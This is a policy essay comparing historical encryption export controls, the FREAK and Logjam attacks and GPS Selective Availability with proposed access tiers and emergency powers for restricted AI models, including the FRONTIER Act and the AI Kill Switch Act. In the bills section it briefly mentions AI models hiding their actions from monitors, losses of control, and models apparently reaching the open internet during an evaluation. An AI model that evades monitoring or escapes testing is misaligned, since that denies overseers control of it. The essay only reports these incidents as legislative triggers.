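A key is a string of binary digits, or bits. Each added bit doubles the number of possible keys, and so doubles the work of an attacker who tries them all. A 128-bit key, the usual strong version by the late 1990s, has 2^88 (about 3.1 × 10^26) times as many possibilities as a 40-bit key.

| Key length | Possible keys | Search time on a 1992 personal computer | Search time on a machine that tries every 40-bit key in one second |
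|---|---|---|---|
| 40 bits | 1.1 trillion | About a month | 1 second |
| 56 bits | 72 quadrillion | About 5,500 years | 18 hours |
| 128 bits | 3.4 × 10^38 | About 3 × 10^25 years | About 10^19 years |

The one-month figure is Diffie and Landau's estimate, and the other times follow from it by doubling. A limit set in bits goes out of date because each doubling of computer speed offsets one bit of key length. If speed doubles every eighteen months, a 56-bit key becomes as weak in 24 years as a 40-bit key was at the start. Special hardware can make longer keys breakable much sooner. In 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, spent $250,000 on a machine that could break 56-bit keys.

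These figures apply to the key that scrambles the message. Two computers must first agree on this key, and common methods for doing so rely on much longer numbers, which attackers break with mathematics instead of trying every possibility. Export rules limited these numbers to 512 bits, which was weak for this purpose.

According to Diffie and Landau, 40-bit encryption is unlikely to have pleased either side. It was too weak for business plans or personnel files, which have to stay secret for longer than a month. But even weak encryption would have hampered the NSA if widely used, because interception equipment must select messages for recording within a fraction of a second.

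The export limits also made strong encryption scarcer inside the United States, where no law restricted it. The typical American computer company made more than half its sales abroad. A separate domestic version was expensive to make and would have shown foreign customers that theirs was worse. Diffie and Landau worked for Sun Microsystems, a computer maker with an interest in freer exports. They concede that companies would have paid for two versions if American customers had wanted security badly enough.

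### Exceptions for favoured customers

In November 1996 President Clinton ordered non-military encryption moved from the munitions list to the Commerce Department's list of dual-use goods. Commerce normally had to consider whether foreign companies already sold similar products, but Clinton exempted encryption from that requirement. His order, quoted in the Bureau of Export Administration's *Encryption Items Transferred From the U.S. Munitions List* (1996), states that exports could do harm even where comparable foreign products existed, and that the facts were classified.

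The new rules allowed companies to export 56-bit products for two years if they committed to developing or selling "key recovery" products, which let officials with legal authority read messages without the user's cooperation or knowledge. Companies had to show progress every six months to keep this permission. Earlier that year, as Tech Monitor reported, the National Research Council had recommended making 56-bit products easy to export and raising the limit as technology improved.

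Two years later, the government dropped the key-recovery commitments and sorted foreign customers into classes. The Bureau of Export Administration's *Encryption Items* (1998) allowed these exports without an individual licence, after a technical review and never to seven countries that the US accused of supporting terrorism:

| Foreign customer | Strength | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| Anyone | 56 bits | None on purpose |
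| Subsidiaries of US companies | Any | Internal company use |
| Banks and insurers in listed countries | Any | Financial communications |
| Health organisations in listed countries | Any | No foreign drug makers or military health bodies |
| Online merchants in listed countries | Any | Buying and selling only |

An airline in a listed country that qualified as an online merchant could therefore use strong encryption to sell tickets, but that status did not let it use the same encryption for its engineers' email. The exporter could do little to check which messages the airline encrypted.

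Browser makers enforced a similar distinction in software. Their export versions contained full-strength encryption but switched it on only for websites with a special certificate, which at first only financial organisations could get. Like Fable and Mythos, the weak and strong versions were the same program with different permissions. But the browser ran on the user's own computer, and a free Australian program, Fortify for Netscape, modified the export version to use 128-bit encryption with any site that supported it.

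### Bernstein's lawsuit

As a doctoral student at Berkeley, Daniel Bernstein wrote an encryption program called Snuffle. Its source code filled less than four printed pages. He asked the State Department whether he could publish it. The department replied that Snuffle was a munition and that he needed a licence even for an academic paper describing it. He sued in February 1995, and the department then dropped its claim about the paper.

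He continued the case against Commerce after the 1996 transfer. Commerce let anyone export source code in a printed book but not the same code on a floppy disk. Posting it online counted as an export unless the person posting it took adequate precautions against downloads from abroad.

In May 1999 a federal appeals court ruled for Bernstein by two votes to one. The U.S. Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit's *Bernstein v. USDOJ* (1999) sets out the majority's reasoning:

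1. Cryptographers use source code to express ideas precisely, as mathematicians use equations, so the First Amendment protects it.
2. A rule that requires a licence before publication is a prior restraint on speech, which courts accept only with strict safeguards.
3. Commerce's rules lacked those safeguards. Officials could refuse a licence whenever they thought an export inconsistent with national security or foreign policy, the 90-day limit on decisions disappeared if they referred a case to the president, and no court could review a refusal.

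The government argued that it controlled the code because of what the code did, regardless of any ideas the code expressed. Judge Thomas Nelson agreed in his dissent. He wrote that most people who want encryption code want it to protect their messages, and that few can read it. The majority replied that speech keeps its protection even when it is also useful. But the majority stressed that its ruling was narrow, and it gave no opinion on object code, the form of a program that a computer runs directly.

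AI model weights are closer to object code than to Snuffle's four pages, because nobody can read a model's ideas in billions of numbers, so the ruling would have given only weak support to a developer who wanted to publish weights. The court also withdrew the opinion to rehear the case, and the government loosened the rules before the rehearing, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice*. In 2003 a district judge found that Bernstein no longer had standing to sue.

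### What remained after 2000

On 14 January 2000, the Bureau of Export Administration's *Revisions to Encryption Items* (2000) allowed exports of encryption products with any key length to individuals and companies everywhere except the seven excluded countries. Most products still needed a technical review. Programmers could post open-source encryption code online once they had told the government where to find it.

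Foreign governments could buy widely sold retail products without a licence, but sales of other products to them still needed one. In October a later Bureau of Export Administration rule, also titled *Revisions to Encryption Items*, removed the distinction between government and other customers for the European Union and eight other countries.

Current US rules keep a narrower form of the distinction. Exporters still need a licence to sell some products, such as high-capacity network equipment, to governments outside a list of mostly allied countries, but they can sell the same products to many private buyers under those governments without one. This fits the original purpose better than a limit on all foreigners, since governments are among the main intelligence targets. It is also easier to enforce, because a ministry that buys network equipment usually has to deal with the seller directly.

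### FREAK and Logjam

The weak export modes stayed in software long after companies had stopped needing them, partly so that new programs could still connect to old ones. In 2015 researchers showed that attackers could exploit these modes against up-to-date browsers.

When a browser connects to a secure website, it lists the encryption methods it supports and the site chooses one. An attacker who controls part of the network between them can change the request to ask for export-grade encryption. In the FREAK attack, published that March, the site then sent a 512-bit key, and some browsers accepted it even though they had not asked for it. The attacker could break the key and read the traffic.

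More than a third of sites with trusted certificates, including the NSA's own, were vulnerable to the FREAK attack, according to Virus Bulletin's *FREAK attack takes HTTPS connections back to 1990s security* (2015). In *Attack of the week* (2015), the cryptographer Matthew Green writes that many servers kept using the same weak 512-bit key until someone restarted them, so breaking it once exposed many connections. People had believed that almost no servers still offered export encryption, and that breaking a key for every connection would be too much work.

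The Logjam attack, published in May, exploited a flaw in the rules for setting up a secure connection. *Imperfect Forward Secrecy*, the paper that introduced it, found that 82% of vulnerable servers relied on the same 512-bit parameters. After a week of computation on those parameters, the researchers could break each connection in about a minute. This let them compromise 7% of the secure sites among the million most popular. Browser makers responded by rejecting such short keys.

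These attacks required control of part of the victim's network, which limited who could carry them out. But they put Americans as well as foreigners at risk, fifteen years after the government had dropped the export limits. Bhargavan, who helped discover both attacks, concluded in a workshop talk that "obsolete crypto can bite you decades later." Nobody could remove the export modes from all the servers and browsers that still had them.

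### The error in the GPS signal

A GPS receiver works out its position from the time that signals take to arrive from several satellites. A timing error of a tenth of a microsecond changes the apparent distance to a satellite by 30 metres. Under its Selective Availability policy, the US military disturbed the public signal so that a civilian receiver's calculated position wandered by up to 100 metres, and occasionally more. Aviation Today's *The Real Reason Selective Availability Was Turned Off* (2000) describes the purpose as preventing adversaries from using the system's full accuracy.

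The reasoning was sound, because a hiker can usually manage with an error of 100 metres, but a missile with that error will probably miss the building it is aimed at. The military encrypted the precise signal to keep it for its own receivers.

Civilians soon learned to cancel the error with a method called differential correction, which works because receivers in the same region that use the same satellites are wrong by nearly the same amount. Suppose a station at a precisely known point in a harbour finds that its measured distance from a satellite is 40 metres too long. It broadcasts that figure, and a ship 50 kilometres away subtracts 40 metres from its own measurement. The station repeats this for each satellite every few seconds, since the error keeps changing. An adversary could have set up its own station. In the 1990s the US Coast Guard ran such a service, usually accurate to within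 10 metres, even though another part of the government had added the error.

Clinton had promised in 1996 to end the error by 2006, but the government switched it off at midnight on 1 May 2000. *Data From the First Week*, an official comparison, reports that 95% of readings from a fixed receiver in Kentucky fell within a radius of 45.0 metres with the error on and 6.3 metres with it off. The area a user had to search was therefore about fifty times smaller.

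The Pentagon kept the ability to deny GPS to an enemy. Lopez reported in FlightGlobal in 2000 that it was developing ways to jam the signal in a war zone while civilians elsewhere kept using it. Jamming harms civilians in the war zone too, but the deliberate error had affected every civilian user in the world, even in peacetime. In 2007 the government decided to buy its next generation of satellites without the ability to add this error. According to *Selective Availability*, an official summary, this removed a source of uncertainty that had worried civilian users.

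### When a weaker public version works

A weak version offers little protection if adversaries can get a strong one elsewhere. *Growing Development of Foreign Encryption Products* (Hoffman, Balenson and colleagues, June 1999) found that development outside the United States was growing and spreading to more countries. The survey covered 805 products from 35 countries, according to *A Worldwide Survey of Encryption Products* (Schneier, Seidel and Vijayakumar, 2016). But the Commerce Department's Bureau of Export Administration maintained in its *2000 Foreign Policy Report* (2000) that export controls could be "very effective", because only a few countries, most of them friendly, could make highly sophisticated encryption.

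A count of products doesn't measure their quality or how many people used them, so the survey doesn't refute Commerce. Most people use whatever comes with their computer, and American companies dominated that market. The limits therefore probably weakened encryption for foreigners who took no special care, including some criminals and officials, but did little against anyone prepared to look for a better product. Fable's filters will probably work the same way once an open-weight model can do what they block.

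GPS had no full substitute in the 1990s. Russia's satellite system, GLONASS, carried no deliberate error, but by 2000 too few of its satellites worked. Selective Availability failed because users could repair the weak version. The signal still contained the accurate information, and a nearby station could measure the error added to it. The export browser also contained the strong encryption, which only needed to be switched on. A weak version is much harder to repair if the supplier leaves out the strong capability or keeps it on a server that users can't alter.

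The supplier must also be able to keep the strong version from people outside its access class. This was fairly easy with military GPS because receivers needed secret keys. With encryption, the government could control large companies but not individual programmers. Philip Zimmermann wrote Pretty Good Privacy, an email encryption program with keys far above the export limit. A federal grand jury investigated him for more than a year, and then the case was dropped without explanation. MIT Press printed the program's source code in a typeface that computers could scan easily, and the government did not challenge the book. Websites that offered strong encryption to Americans had to keep foreigners from downloading it, much as Anthropic had to tell foreign users from American ones in June 2026.

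Licensing figures are weak evidence of how well enforcement worked. In fiscal year 1999 the government processed 1,749 applications for encryption exports and denied 20, or about 1%. Exporters may not have applied for sales they expected officials to refuse. But officials still examined over 1,500 sales, worth about $3.7 billion, before approving them.

A weak version also has to harm honest users less than it improves security. SpaceDaily reported that the GPS error could leave drivers unsure which of two parallel roads they were on, and emergency crews unsure which side of a highway to go to. The error also hindered American troops in the 1991 Gulf War. The army had too few military receivers and bought civilian ones, so the government temporarily turned the error off.

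This balance can change quickly as a technology spreads. The White House's *Improving the Civilian Global Positioning System (GPS)* (2000) reported more than 4 million users and projected that the market would double in three years. Suppose, with invented figures, that the error cost each user $20 a year, or $80 million in total, and was worth $320 million a year to national security. If the number of users doubled in three years while better workarounds halved the security value, both figures would reach $160 million and the error would have no net benefit.

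## Proposals for setting access classes by public rule

In 1998, a published US rule specified how strong an encryption product a foreign bank could buy. A foreign bank that wants a restricted AI model today has no such rule to consult, because developers decide most applications and the US government reviews new models in secret. Researchers have proposed general schemes for deciding who gets a model. Bills in Congress mainly address the narrower problem of when the government may cut off access and how a developer can challenge it.

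### Differential access for cyber defenders

Differential access is a 2025 proposal to distribute AI models with advanced hacking abilities so that defenders gain more from them than attackers do. A developer that adopts it plans which defenders to help as well as whom to keep out, and chooses among three approaches:

| Approach | Abilities it suits | Who gets them | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
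| Promote access | Modest ones, such as those of widely available open models | Everyone, with extra help for chosen defenders | Little oversight |
| Manage access | Medium- and higher-risk ones | Vetted users, in tiers | Complicated to run |
| Deny by default | Those that could give a small criminal group the powers of a state | A few defenders, under continuous monitoring | Most defenders go without |

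Even under deny by default, some defenders get access to the model. If none did, they would be unprepared when an attacker stole it or built a similar one.

The choice depends on the model's abilities, the defender and the developer's goal. The proposal uses a scale from Britain's AI Security Institute that runs from 0, for no skill, to 6, for the skill of a well-resourced state. A model's level is its highest score in any area, so a model that scores 2 at one kind of task and 5 at another is a 5. Safeguards can lower the level. Developers judge defenders by their maturity, meaning how securely they can use the model, and by how much damage an attack on them would do to others. Defenders normally have to be more mature to use a stronger model.

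In one example, a developer has a model that finds complex flaws in code. The developer wants to reduce the number of flaws in widely used open-source libraries, so it selects vetted security researchers and open-source developers. It works with companies that build products on the model to give these people a flaw-finding tool before the wider release. Project Glasswing has since shown a problem with this plan, because maintainers could not repair flaws as fast as the model found them. A developer that wanted more flaws repaired might choose fewer researchers and pay more maintainers.

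The proposal is a voluntary guide for developers. Developers also make all the decisions, so a defender who is turned down can only ask the same company to reconsider.

### A tier for every system

Toh and Jain would give regulators much of this authority. In their Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model, an independent body such as a national AI safety institute certifies each AI system's tier, which determines who may use the system. Systems for learning have deliberately limited abilities, and anyone may download them anonymously. Systems for exploration are for research and development, and their identity checks and monitoring become stricter as their abilities increase. Only vetted organisations may use frontier systems, and the host records their use.

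A system gets a tier from 1 to 3 on each of four measures: capability (C), autonomy (A), the consequences of failure in its field (D), and its declared use and safety record (S). Its overall tier is the highest of them:

T = max(T_C, T_A, T_D, T_S)

A homework assistant might belong in tier 1 by use and field and in tier 2 by capability. If it can also work unattended for days and spend the school's money, its autonomy could put it in tier 3, where pupils could not use it. The company selling it could move it to tier 2 by removing that autonomy, but not by relabelling it.

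A separate rule limits how widely a regulator may open access. The limit tightens as capability, autonomy or potential consequences increase, and reaches zero at the capability ceiling. Toh and Jain specify the direction of these relationships but give no numbers. They describe their curves as illustrative, leave the ceiling to a companion framework and report no trial. The measure S is also hard to use as written, because it combines the risk of the declared use, which should restrict access as it rises, with the safety record, which should widen access as it improves.

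The missing detail could change Claude Fable's tier. A regulator that tested the underlying model would put Fable in tier 3, and the public would lose access to it. A regulator that tested the service with its classifiers running might find much weaker abilities and choose tier 2. Nobody can apply the scheme to hosted models until it has a rule on whether to test the model or the service.

### The FRONTIER Act

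Congress has come closest to defining access classes in section 8 of the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a U.S. House bill that Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan introduced on 23 July. The bill would let the commerce secretary suspend or restrict a frontier model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk, which it defines with the same thresholds for deaths, injuries and damage as California's SB 53. The order could apply only to "particular persons or categories of persons", particular purposes or particular channels of access, and it could depend on safeguards. The secretary could therefore stop public use of a model but let hospitals keep it, or allow it only with a certain classifier running.

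The secretary would normally have to warn the developer first and give it a chance to fix the problem. A provisional order could last at most 45 days. A final order would need a written finding that states its factual basis, and would lapse after 90 days unless the secretary made a new finding. If the developer applied to have an order lifted, the secretary would have 14 days to decide. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), the developer could also seek a quick hearing at which the secretary would have to justify the order, and could then go to court.

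This is much better than the June export order, which gave Anthropic no details and only ninety minutes to comply. But the secretary would have to publish only final orders, renewals and rescissions. A restriction as short as June's 18-day one could begin without any public explanation, although Congress would receive a copy within three days.

The bill also leaves open whether it matters that other models can do the same thing, a question that divided Anthropic and the government in June. Under the bill, a model's help with a weapon creates a catastrophic risk only if that help "is not publicly available". However, the bill's exception for public information covers only information available from a source other than a general-purpose AI model. A developer could cite the first provision to argue that what other models can do matters, and the secretary could cite the second to argue that it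 doesn't.

Developers with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion of AI development spending over three years would have to hire an independent verification organisation licensed by the Commerce Department. If the verifier found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to tell the secretary within 72 hours. The Foundation for American Innovation (FAI) supports this arrangement because specialists would do the assessments and the department would step in only for imminent catastrophes.

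*Congress moves at tech pace* criticises the same feature, arguing that the government would learn about many incidents but could act only on large ones. Developers would have to report any loss of control of a frontier model, even if nobody was hurt. The break-in at Hugging Face fell below California's reporting threshold but would probably count here, so it would have to be reported. Commerce could restrict the model, however, only if it also found an imminent catastrophic risk.

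### The AI Kill Switch Act

The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a bill introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives by Democrat Ted Lieu and Republican Nathaniel Moran, would give the Department of Homeland Security emergency powers. It covers companies that earn at least $500 million a year from hosted AI systems whose computing power would cost more than $100 million. These companies would have to be able to shut down a system or suspend a single account, user or pattern of use.

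| | FRONTIER Act | AI Kill Switch Act |
|---|---|---|
| Who gives the order | Commerce secretary | Homeland Security secretary |
| Trigger | Imminent catastrophic risk | An incident that has already occurred |
| Duration | Up to 45 days, then 90 days at a time | No limit in the text |
| Company's challenge | Hearing, then court | Petition within 48 hours, answer within five days; court review also available |
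| Notice to users | Through published final orders | Direct, where practicable |
| Highest daily penalty | $10 million per violation | $20 million |

The order would stay in force while the secretary considered a petition, and a petition left unanswered would count as refused. Users would have no appeal under the bill, even though the secretary could order a company to suspend an account that the secretary considers a risk. The account's owner might learn of the order but could not use the bill's procedure to show that it was a mistake.

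The incidents that trigger the power include loss of control, a model hiding its actions from monitors, and unintended conduct that kills at least ten people or does $100 million of economic damage. They count only if they occur "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing". That exclusion could be a problem. Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026) reports that OpenAI said the Hugging Face incident occurred during an internal evaluation, so OpenAI could argue that the power would not have applied. Homeland Security could reply that the models left the test when they reached the open internet, but Congress could easily settle the point in the bill's text.

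### Status, and limits on the government

Neither bill has become law. The House sent the FRONTIER Act to two committees the day it was introduced, and LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists no later action. In August, Lieu said that Congress needed to pass his bill this year (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *‘AI Kill Switch’ bill needs to be passed this year*, 2026). Both bills will lapse when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and their sponsors would then have to reintroduce them.

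Senators have discussed a broader power to block unsafe releases, which Anthropic also supports. A September draft would create this power and make developers legally responsible for taking reasonable care (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). The commerce secretary could ask developers to prove that they had taken such care (Reuters, 2026, *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks*). The talks had stalled by 29 September (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*). In November, lawmakers formed a bipartisan caucus to work on AI safety legislation (Wheatley, 2026, *Lawmakers form bipartisan caucus to create meaningful AI safety legislation*).

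The Center for American Progress accepts that a president may need to restrict a model temporarily. It wants any such restriction to come with mandatory disclosure, access to the courts and possibly a congressional override, whichever legal power the government uses. Covering every legal power would close a gap in the FRONTIER Act. The act makes section 8 the government's only route for restricting a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk, but officials who gave another reason, such as foreign policy, could still try to use export law.

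Congress would find an override difficult to use. Since a Supreme Court decision in 1983, it has not been able to cancel an executive action by its own vote. It must pass a bill, which the president can veto, so overriding a determined president would normally take two thirds of both houses. Congress could get more control by passing a law that ends any restriction after, say, 60 days unless both houses vote to extend it.

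### A hospital network applies

Suppose a network of twelve hospitals in Portugal has four security staff. It asks an American developer for access to a restricted model that can write exploits, because it wants to test its own patient-record system.

Under differential access, the developer would probably manage access to such a model or deny it by default. An attack on the hospitals could cost lives, which is a reason to give them access, but four people may struggle to secure the accounts and use the results. The proposal notes that hospitals are often attractive targets with weak defences, and recommends reaching such organisations through suppliers that protect many customers. In one of its schemes, the model's owner keeps the strongest system and runs simulated attacks for others. The hospitals would get a test and a report instead of the model, which is probably safer. They would still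 need a provider that was willing to serve them and had the developer's approval.

Toh and Jain's scheme would put the model in the frontier tier. The hospitals have a legitimate need, since they want to test their own system, but they would also have to show that they are responsible and have adequate safeguards. The scheme does not specify whether an American or a Portuguese institute would judge this. Toh and Jain suggest an international body that would publish common criteria, as the Internet Engineering Task Force does for internet protocols. But the Task Force's standards are voluntary, and it doesn't decide whether a particular company may connect to the internet. If the new body worked the same way, someone else with authority would still have to decide the hospitals' application.

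Neither House bill gives the hospitals a right to apply for access, so the developer would decide whether to grant it. The bills would matter if the government later restricted the model. Under the FRONTIER Act, the secretary could bar foreign users but exempt hospitals that test their own systems. If the order contained no exemption, the developer, but not the hospitals, could seek one by applying to have the order partly lifted. Under the AI Kill Switch Act, the hospitals might receive a notice halfway through a test. Homeland Security would have to consider the risk of disrupting critical infrastructure when it wrote the shutdown rules, but those rules might not protect infrastructure abroad.

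### An appeal for applicants

RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* asks who sets the tiers, on what published criteria, and what recourse people have if they are denied access. The bills provide recourse only for developers. Constitutional law would not help the Portuguese hospitals much either. The right to due process binds the government rather than private companies, and the Supreme Court held in 2020 that foreign organisations operating abroad have no rights under the US Constitution.

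A statute could create a modest right of appeal. The developer would publish its criteria, decide by a deadline and give written reasons. An outside reviewer would then check whether the developer had applied the criteria properly. American laboratories already get written reasons when the government refuses to exclude a weakened pathogen from its rules. Detailed reasons could help a dishonest applicant write a better application, so the developer might show some evidence only to the reviewer.

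Liability is harder to settle. If a reviewer forced a developer to admit an applicant who then misused the model, the developer could fairly object to paying for the harm. The reviewer could instead have the power to order a new decision by different staff. The developer would still make the final choice, but it would find it harder to maintain a refusal that was arbitrary or favoured its own products. The case for an appeal is stronger for people who lose access they already have, because they may have built their work around the model.

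### Capture, delay and foreign rivals

Public rules could serve the companies they are meant to control. Under the FRONTIER Act, developers would choose and hire their own verifiers, who might go easy on a client to keep its business. The bill has serious protections against this. Verifiers must show that they are independent of the industry, they can lose their licences if models they verified prove inadequately protected, and a government auditor would report on the market every year. But the bill would also make verifiers immune from lawsuits over catastrophic harm, except for deaths and serious injuries caused by their wilful misconduct. Immunity may encourage firms to become verifiers, but it would leave the threat of losing a licence as the main deterrent to lax verification.

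Americans for Responsible Innovation, or ARI (2026), and other groups told Senate leaders in September that the government should set binding standards itself and require independent audits. This would reduce companies' influence, though officials can also become too close to an industry or favour particular firms. RUSI argues that capture is easier without a common standard, because each developer then has to negotiate with the government alone. A company already in a dispute with the government has little power to refuse its terms. A published rule would at least let competitors and the public see when officials made an exception.

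Delays are likely no matter who runs the system. The FRONTIER Act gives a new under secretary of commerce 180 days to write the main rules, longer than Anthropic took to release three versions of Fable. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* lists the many duties that official would have, from licensing verifiers to reviewing incident reports. RUSI suggests starting with basic disclosure and published criteria for a review, then adding formal standards later. That would reduce the delay in writing rules, but not the wait for decisions on applications. Hospitals would also need a time limit for those decisions and an agency with enough staff to meet it.

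A federal law might also weaken protections that states already have. The FRONTIER Act would stop states from imposing new duties on developers for catastrophic-risk transparency, audits and incident reports. *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain* (Londono, 2026) argues that a federal framework has to replace state rules because differing state rules are costly and confusing. ARI and its allies want a federal minimum that states can exceed. Londono's argument is strongest for access rules, since a developer could hardly apply fifty different definitions of a trusted hospital. It is weaker for incident reports, because a developer can send them to several governments. States could keep collecting these reports until the new federal office was working.

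Restrictions may also push customers towards foreign rivals. RUSI notes that Huawei markets the Chinese model DeepSeek in Africa and Latin America, while governments and companies elsewhere are building their own models. If the Portuguese hospitals must wait a year for an American model, they may download a Chinese one instead. Toh and Jain concede that some developers will publish powerful weights regardless, and claim only that tiers would make this rarer and more expensive. Published criteria and an appeal would at least make American models more dependable for customers abroad.

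Access would remain unequal even under a fair procedure, because large companies can afford the staff, certificates and secure equipment that help applicants pass vetting. The proposal for differential access acknowledges that tiers can widen this gap, so it favours suppliers whose work protects many others. That works well when the Portuguese hospitals use common software, but if their patient-record system is used nowhere else, they need someone to test it directly. A public rule could require developers to reserve some testing for such organisations and fund it with fees from larger customers.
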